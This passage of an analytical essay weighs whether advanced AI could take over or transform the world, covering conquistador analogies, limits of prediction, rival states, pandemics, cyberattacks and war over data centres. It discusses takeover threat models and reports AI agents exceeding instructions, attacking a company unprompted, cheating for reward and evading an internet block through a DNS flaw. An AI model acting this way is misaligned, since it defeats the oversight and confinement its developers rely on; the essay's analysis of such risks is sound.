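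In 1521 Hernán Cortés captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons and 13 boats. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and conquered it. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Critics object that the Spanish had a lot of help. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army. Smallpox killed many people on all sides and wrecked the Aztec chain of command.

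In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. For example, it could act as strategic adviser to one side in a world war and end up in control. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled over the people who had helped them.

The objection about disease is harder to answer. Epidemics didn't help the Portuguese in Asia, but Albuquerque mostly took ports rather than whole states. Disease was present in both cases where an empire fell, so the three examples can't show that better technology and strategy would have been enough. They do show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society by exploiting its divisions, though not how often this works, since all three are successes. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, said that the cases don't prove anything about AI.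 By the time of a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo had read more history and had not changed the overall conclusion.

### Limits on prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that physics makes it impossible for a superintelligence to plan for every possible response, though some stories assume it could. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome, and nobody can measure the starting point perfectly.

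Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5^12 ≈ 244 million

which turns an uncertainty the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Better measurements help surprisingly little. If a machine could measure the ball's position 1,000 times as precisely, it could predict only

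ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3

more bounces.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts these limits but argues that they wouldn't stop AI from outsmarting humanity. One good reason, given by a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a sensible planner chooses plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. A general who can't predict the weather a month ahead can still bring both coats and sunscreen.

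People face the same chaos as AI, so the outcome depends on how much better AI could be than its opponents. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's article, frames this as a question of how close people are to the skill ceiling, the best possible performance at the skills that matter in a conflict. AI would have only a small advantage if people are already near that ceiling, but people would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it. Chaos makes a secret plan with hundreds of precisely timed steps implausible, but it does little to rule out a takeover by AI that adapts as events unfold.

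### Resources and rivals

Good plans also need money, equipment and people willing to carry them out. According to one claim in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objected that a project might not need to match the whole economy if it could control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain, to $1 trillion, would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. Christiano also thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs.

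AI companies have since become much larger. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so it would need a 250-fold gain to reach the $10 trillion that once required a 10,000-fold gain. A 250-fold gain is still enormous, and as Christiano argued, a takeover by a small group is still plausible mainly if its abilities jump quickly and catch everyone else unprepared.

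Rival states will have AI too, so the leader's advantage depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a lead of 6.5 months is worth a factor of

10^(6.5/12) ≈ 3.5

which is unlikely to be enough to conquer the world. During an intelligence explosion the same lead could be worth far more. If effective compute grew a thousandfold a year, it would be worth a factor of about 42. But a lead might not last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the argument that rivals could erase it through espionage.

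Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a state that is losing in every other way can still threaten to destroy its attacker. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks states could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test these predictions, and *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the technical possibility of a decisive advantage "deeply uncertain".

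Fear of AI could change the balance of power, or start a war, even if no AI could really defeat a state. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky.

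Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between countries would give little protection if the AIs on every side joined forces against people. That they would join forces is a much stronger assumption than that AI could outnumber people. Systems from competing companies would have to share an aim, trust each other and avoid discovery. Anthropic found that present-day agents struggle with long-term teamwork. In Sotala's example, rivalry between AIs makes them act early.

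### Whether AI would try

Karnofsky argues that people should worry about any technology that could end civilisation if it "tried", even before asking why it would. But capability alone doesn't determine the risk. As Sotala notes, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war without any superhuman intelligence. So far no one has chosen to. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes able to defeat humanity, and a 10% chance that AI with this ability would make a coordinated attempt. The chance of an attempt is then

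0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

A person could therefore accept all of Karnofsky's argument and still consider a takeover unlikely.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why AI might seek power. Developers reward a system's behaviour but can't easily see the goals behind it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. AI wouldn't have to be conscious or hate people to seek power. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant, without malice towards ants.

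Some evidence supports part of this. Current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward. They can also often tell when developers are testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. But cheating on a task is very different from wanting to overthrow governments, and the evidence doesn't show how likely one is to lead to the other. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

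People could also provide the motive by ordering obedient AI to defeat their rivals or seize their own government. Making AI follow instructions reliably would not prevent that. Some of the outcomes that concern Critch and Krueger could happen without any motive for conquest, because many AI systems, each doing the job its owner wanted, could together cause changes that nobody can stop.

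## How AI could outperform institutions and change little

AI could outperform human institutions without causing an economic boom or defeating a state. In a few fields, AI has already outperformed a whole profession, and so far the wider world has changed little. None of these systems was better at nearly everything, but they show what can happen after a machine does an institution's work better than the institution.

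### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. For fifty years they had to find each one by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, write that a single structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Laboratories have solved about 130,000 of them, which at that price comes to

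130,000 × $100,000 = $13 billion

In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its AlphaFold2 model in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. According to Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, AlphaFold2 was the first AI model to do as well as laboratory experiments. The biologist Andrei Lupas, who helped assess the results, said, "It will change everything." AlphaFold2 has since predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about 1,500 times as many as experiments had determined.

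Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving protein structures experimentally at almost the same rate after AlphaFold, and published them in equally good journals. Biologists used the predictions to make experiments easier rather than to replace them. Turning X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional model is quicker with a similar structure to start from, and AlphaFold could supply one for proteins that had no known relatives. For those proteins, the share of experiments that used a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

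Spending money on structural biology experiments may not be the best use of it. Hill and Stein point out that many structural biologists have tenure and may prefer to continue the work they trained for. They also think AI could still replace the experiments once researchers trust it more.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing proteins that had no known structure before it with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Part of that could be attention shifting between the groups rather than more research overall. They found no similar rise in early drug research in the first three years, although the data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep private.

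Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more flattering picture, based on a study by the Innovation Growth Lab. Researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work connected with it as to cite typical structural biology. But the most productive biologists were also more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so they might have submitted more structures anyway. Typical structural biology is also an easy standard to beat. The Innovation Growth Lab itself calls the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*. Google DeepMind supported the study, as the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges in *Impacts of AI in science*.

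### Weather forecasts and mathematics

Weather centres have long made forecasts by solving the equations of physics on supercomputers. In 2023, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, by Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced an AI model called GraphCast. GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

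The European Centre built its own AI model and has run it alongside the physics model since February 2025. GraphCast also relied on the institution it outperformed. It learned from decades of weather records that the Centre had reconstructed with a physics model, and each forecast has to start from a weather centre's estimate of the current weather. A more accurate forecast also helps only people who can act on it, such as an airline that can reroute its planes around a storm. A farmer can't move a wheat field out of the way of hail, even with an extra day's warning.

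In mathematics, the gap between a result and its use can be even wider. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for eighty years, but no engineering work depended on the answer.

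Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, matters far more in practice because AI training consists largely of it. The method taught at school takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, and then a proof that no method can lower it further. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes both results.

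The exponent shows how fast the work grows as matrices get larger, but it leaves out fixed overhead. Earlier record-breaking methods had so much overhead that nobody uses them. Suppose a method takes *C* × *n*^2.25 steps. It beats the school method only when

*n*^0.75 > *C*

The same theorem could speed up AI training or have no practical use, depending on the size of *C*. If *C* is 1,000, the new method is faster once *n* passes 10,000, a size that AI developers work with every day. If *C* is a million, *n* has to pass 100 million, and storing just one such matrix would take about 20 million gigabytes.

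### Why success in one field is weak evidence

AI first outperformed professionals in fields where people had already collected a lot of data and agreed on how to score an answer. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that had cost billions of dollars to produce, and CASP gave it a fair test. No comparable database exists for mergers, peace negotiations or well-run hospitals. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how AI will do in the fields that suit it least, nearly all of which it must master to pass the threshold.

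AlphaFold and GraphCast are also separate systems, and neither can do what the other does. General-purpose models are better evidence. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But people can check proofs and security flaws, so the list has the same bias.

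The modest effects of these successes are only weak evidence that AI past the threshold would change little. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but people still had to decide which proteins to study and what to do about them. A system past the threshold could do those later steps as well. For it to change little, something would have to stop people from using it widely, or the change would have to come before AI reached the threshold.

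### If developers pause or withhold it

The simplest way to prevent AI from having an effect is not to finish building it. OpenAI halted training of its newest models twice in 2026. The first halt came after a large group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

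The second halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

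OpenAI planned to end these halts once it had better safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again later, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

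The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

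To compare these delays, suppose effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year:

| Delay | Length | Growth in effective compute over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 1.09-fold |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | 6 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| Amodei's recommended waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| What Amodei hopes the industry could gain | 1 to 2 years | 10- to 100-fold |
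| The delay in *AI 2040* | 10 years | 10 billion-fold |

These numbers overstate what a company loses by waiting. While it waits, chip makers keep making chips and other researchers keep publishing algorithms, so the company can make up some of the lost time later.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI could improve itself. Waiting after each one would add

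6 × 14 = 84 days

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree with each other by much more than that. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three median dates for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, ranging from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming that developers go as fast as they can.

But a company acting alone can't wait much longer without losing its lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead gives up almost half its lead by waiting six weeks. Investors don't seem to have minded this time, since Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can have many causes. President Trump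 has said the United States wants to stay ahead of China and so is not "putting on brakes."

A longer pause would need government action. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. Each country would need a way to check that the other isn't cheating. This gets harder every year because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project would need. If the agreement collapsed late, the countries could have far more chips than when they signed it, and AI might then advance faster than it would have without a pause.

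In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits, with no end date, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes these limits as evolving. If "people" includes people who use AI, the limits would rise as their tools improved.

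Withholding a completed AI system is less effective than not completing it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for its own research. The public would see little change while the company moved further ahead, so Amodei's waiting period applies to research inside the company. A pause on sales alone might delay an economic boom but still let a small group gain power.

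### If it costs too much to run

AI could outperform institutions at a price that almost nobody can pay. But the institutions are expensive too. If 20,000 experts work for ten years and each costs $200,000 a year, including equipment, the total is

20,000 × 10 × $200,000 = $40 billion

AI that did the same work for $1 billion would be a bargain, but few problems are worth spending that much to solve. A government would probably pay $1 billion to cure a common cancer, but not to redesign a washing machine.

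This would soon change if costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect. The table shows how many such jobs the world could afford on a constant budget of $100 billion a year.

| Years from now | Cost of one job | Jobs that $100 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 100 |
| 2 | $63 million | 1,600 |
| 4 | $3.9 million | 26,000 |
| 6 | $244,000 | 410,000 |
| 10 | $954 | 105 million |

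The prices customers pay have fallen even faster, partly because sellers compete. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and another in which it fell 13-fold.

New costs can push the other way, but they would have to be very large. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If costs fall fourfold a year, they make up for that in

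12 × ln 1.2 / ln 4 ≈ 1.6 months

Chips can also run short even when customers are willing to pay. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because existing customers were using so much of its computing power.

The price of a given job would therefore probably stay high for only a few years. It could stay high for longer if each new generation of AI needed far more computing power and people always needed the newest one. Genewein and colleagues think this is most likely in contests such as cyber defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it. Developers might also use most of their new computing power for research and leave little for customers.

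During those years, only a few governments and companies could afford the best system. Their rivals could not buy the same advantage, so high costs would limit AI's effect on the economy more than its effect on a struggle for power.

### If people limit its tasks

AlphaFold changed little outside biology partly because it answers only one kind of question. People could restrict a much more capable system in the same way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a system that only answers questions an "oracle". A hospital might let an oracle suggest treatments but leave every decision to a doctor.

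If people allowed AI to do only a few tasks, its effect would depend on which ones. A system that worked only on pure mathematics might barely change the economy, but one that worked only on AI research could start an intelligence explosion. By Karnofsky's definition, AI is transformative if it takes over the research behind even one sufficiently important technology.

Competition makes such limits hard to keep. Suppose AI takes an hour to design a part and an engineer takes nine hours to check it. A rival that skips the check can finish ten parts in the time the careful company takes to finish one. Making the AI ten times as fast would save the careful company less than an hour per part, so almost the only way to catch up would be to drop the check too. Limits will probably last longer where mistakes do serious harm and someone is legally responsible for them, as in medicine, or where people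 want a person to do the job. For example, voters might let AI draft laws but not pass them.

Professions may also protect their own tasks, as structural biologists seem to have done, but that protection depends on whoever pays them. If funding agencies decided that a prediction was as good as a $100,000 experiment, much of the experimental work could end within a few years.

The system also has to stay within its limits, and present-day AI doesn't always do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions, according to Condon. In one case they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In another, at the Department of Education, they found keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. Later that year, some of OpenAI's experimental models got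 around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses.

The agents did little harm in these cases. But if developers struggle to confine weaker AI, they may be unable to confine a system that outperforms their whole security team.

### If weaker AI changes the world first

The threshold could also matter less because the transformation has already happened. *AI 2040* is an example, even though its characters delay superintelligence by ten years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the slowdown still involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year". If output doubles every year, growth is 100%. If the growth rate itself doubles, starting from 3%, it passes 30% in the fourth year:

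3% → 6% → 12% → 24% → 48%

On either reading, the economy passes the 30% mark years before superintelligence arrives in 2040. The scenario shows that the two events could come in this order, but it is not evidence that they will.

Genewein and colleagues describe a less dramatic path, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization". Even if the best AI stopped improving, today's abilities would keep getting cheaper. After several years, almost anyone could get work that now takes a huge amount of computing, such as the Bun port, for a few dollars. They suggest society may go through a series of transformations instead of one sudden change when human-level AI arrives. But weak links would still limit the gains.

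Whether AI that outperforms institutions would then add much depends on which limits weaker AI had left in place. If the only remaining limits were land, energy or people's own preferences, better AI might add little. But if they were a few difficult kinds of thinking, AI that could do them would have a very large effect.

Progress by weaker AI wouldn't rule out a second transformation either. AI past the threshold might remove a limit that had seemed permanent, by finding a new source of energy or a way to test drugs without years of trials. AI could also take power more easily if weaker AI already ran most factories, offices and power stations, because a more capable system that gained control of the weaker AI would need far fewer people to cooperate.

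## Pandemics, cyberattacks and wars involving weaker AI

Weaker AI could also do great harm before any system reached the threshold. Someone might use it to cause a pandemic or shut down a power grid, or governments might go to war over who builds the next system. (Weaker AI could also help a small group seize a government, possibly without killing many people.)

These events could differ enormously in size. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive, and AI companies would probably carry on. In a collapse, governments and supply chains would stop working across most of the world. Nobody could make advanced chips for a long time, though the survivors might eventually rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. Even an enormous number of deaths might not cause a collapse. The Black Death killed around a third or more of Europeans in the fourteenth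 century, but most of their kingdoms survived.

### Pandemics

To cause a pandemic on purpose, someone has to want one, obtain a dangerous pathogen and release it. The disease then has to spread faster than governments can contain it. AI could help most with obtaining the pathogen, because it can give unskilled people advice that once came only from trained biologists. It could also make accidents more common if more people tried to work with dangerous pathogens.

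The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the largest survey of expert opinion on this risk. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

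| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

These numbers are rough. The experts gave a slightly higher risk for AI that scores well on a test than for AI that lets half of all non-experts make a virus, though the second is surely more dangerous. The safeguards are also demanding. Developers would have to keep their best models private and stop users from tricking them into giving forbidden help, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Anyone can now download models that are only months behind the best private ones.

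Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to METR (2026), o3 also beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Taken literally, the survey now implies an annual risk of 1.5%. But the experts may have assumed that an AI with such a high score would also be a good laboratory assistant.

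The best evidence on that comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet.

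Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

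AI helps novices far more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

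One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, since reading a plan doesn't teach anyone how to handle living cells. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the conversations from the Active Site trial and found that the AI had often given bad advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI now. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people with some training may gain even more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, but the trial provides little evidence about this group.

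There is little evidence from newer models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan a dangerous project more than a rival model did, and concluded that neither materially helped. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the biological ability of OpenAI's newest flagship model rather than a clear improvement.

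The Active Site results made forecasters slightly less worried. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. After learning that only 5% had, forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition of such an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. Forecasters would put the risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

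So a fivefold increase in novices' success would only slightly more than double the risk. If a share *s* of the risk comes from novices and the rest stays the same, then

1 + 4*s* = 0.7 / 0.3

which makes *s* about one third. The forecasters' estimate for a tenfold increase, 1.3%, implies nearly the same share. Most of the risk they have in mind presumably comes from trained scientists, governments and accidents, and a trial with novices can't show how AI affects those.

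Some people already ask AI for help with worrying research. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Scientists can have legitimate reasons for such work, so a blocked request doesn't prove that anyone wanted to build a weapon.

A pandemic would have to be very severe to stop AI development. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but in 2020 OpenAI still introduced GPT-3 and DeepMind built AlphaFold2. The epidemics in the survey could be much smaller. If investigators traced one to a chatbot, governments might restrict AI, but the deaths alone would not stop companies from building it. To stop them, a disease would have to keep most workers away from chip factories and power stations for many months. To cause extinction, it would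 have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands with closed ports.

### Cyberattacks

AI is already making cyberattacks more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers are combining cheap models with software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses and break in on their own. Someone reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

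Japan's figures show a sharp increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or

830 / 16 ≈ 52 a day

In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day, so the rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the reports don't show how many did or how much damage they caused.

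Most of these attacks are fairly simple. The NCSC says that they exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. But AI can search many systems at once and costs little to run, so a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent could accidentally shut down a hospital's computers.

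More sophisticated attacks may be coming. The NCSC warns in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Two AI models have also solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Even thousands of separate break-ins don't add up to a catastrophe. One reason is that they rarely happen at the same time. Suppose ten power companies each have a 10% chance of an attack shutting them down in a given week. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten shut down together is

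0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

If ten systems all run the same software and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking it, there is a 10% chance that all ten are compromised together. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread worldwide from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. AI could make such events more likely by finding flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. But it also helps developers fix those flaws, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

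The damage also has to last. When hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An attack would kill far more people if it destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, and the blackout continued after hospitals had run out of fuel and cities out of clean water.

Finally, an attacker has to want this much destruction. Criminals usually want a ransom, and a victim with no electricity or banking can't pay one. Governments fear retaliation. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. States may be gaining access now to do serious damage in a war. An AI agent acting without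 orders might not share their restraint. However, the agents that have escaped control so far have done little damage.

A long blackout could kill many thousands of people and stop the data centres in one region, but companies elsewhere would keep developing AI. A cyberattack seems unlikely to cause a global collapse, let alone extinction, unless it also started a war. It could still delay AI if governments responded with strict limits or more developers paused training, as OpenAI has.

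### War to stop a rival's AI

Rendall and colleagues warn that governments might go to war over a rival's AI before it exists. James Fearon described the general problem in 1995. A rising power may promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody can enforce that promise once it is strong. A weaker state may therefore prefer to fight now, even if a deal would be better for both sides.

Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will soon dominate the world. An attack on the rival's data centres would halve that chance but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war, which the government considers equally bad. Attacking looks better if

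*p* / 2 > 0.1

or, in other words, if *p* is above 20%. The decision depends on what the government believes, so a false report that a rival is close to superintelligence could start the same war as a true one.

This danger could also keep the peace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that races for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities,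 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) objects that progress towards superintelligence isn't obvious in the way a nuclear attack is. Governments can use satellites to count data centres but not to detect a better algorithm, and AI research could speed up a great deal without any new buildings. A government might therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one.

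Sabotage might also buy very little time. If a country's effective compute grows tenfold a year, destroying half its chips sets it back by only

12 × ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 3.6 months

as long as it can keep buying chips and improving its algorithms at the same rate. An attacker who wanted a delay of several years would have to strike again and again, which is much closer to a war than to a single act of sabotage. The victim would also have a good reason to hide its next data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the threat only has to discourage governments from racing, and that a few months may be enough to negotiate.

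History gives some reason to expect restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Leaders may behave differently if they think a rival's superintelligence would be permanent.

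Unlike a pandemic or a cyberattack, this kind of war would be aimed at AI development. Data centres would be among the first targets. If the fighting reached Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, AI development could slow everywhere for years. A conflict limited to data centres and chip factories might kill relatively few people, so it could delay the threshold without coming close to a collapse. The greater danger is that one side would respond with nuclear weapons.

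### AI in nuclear decisions

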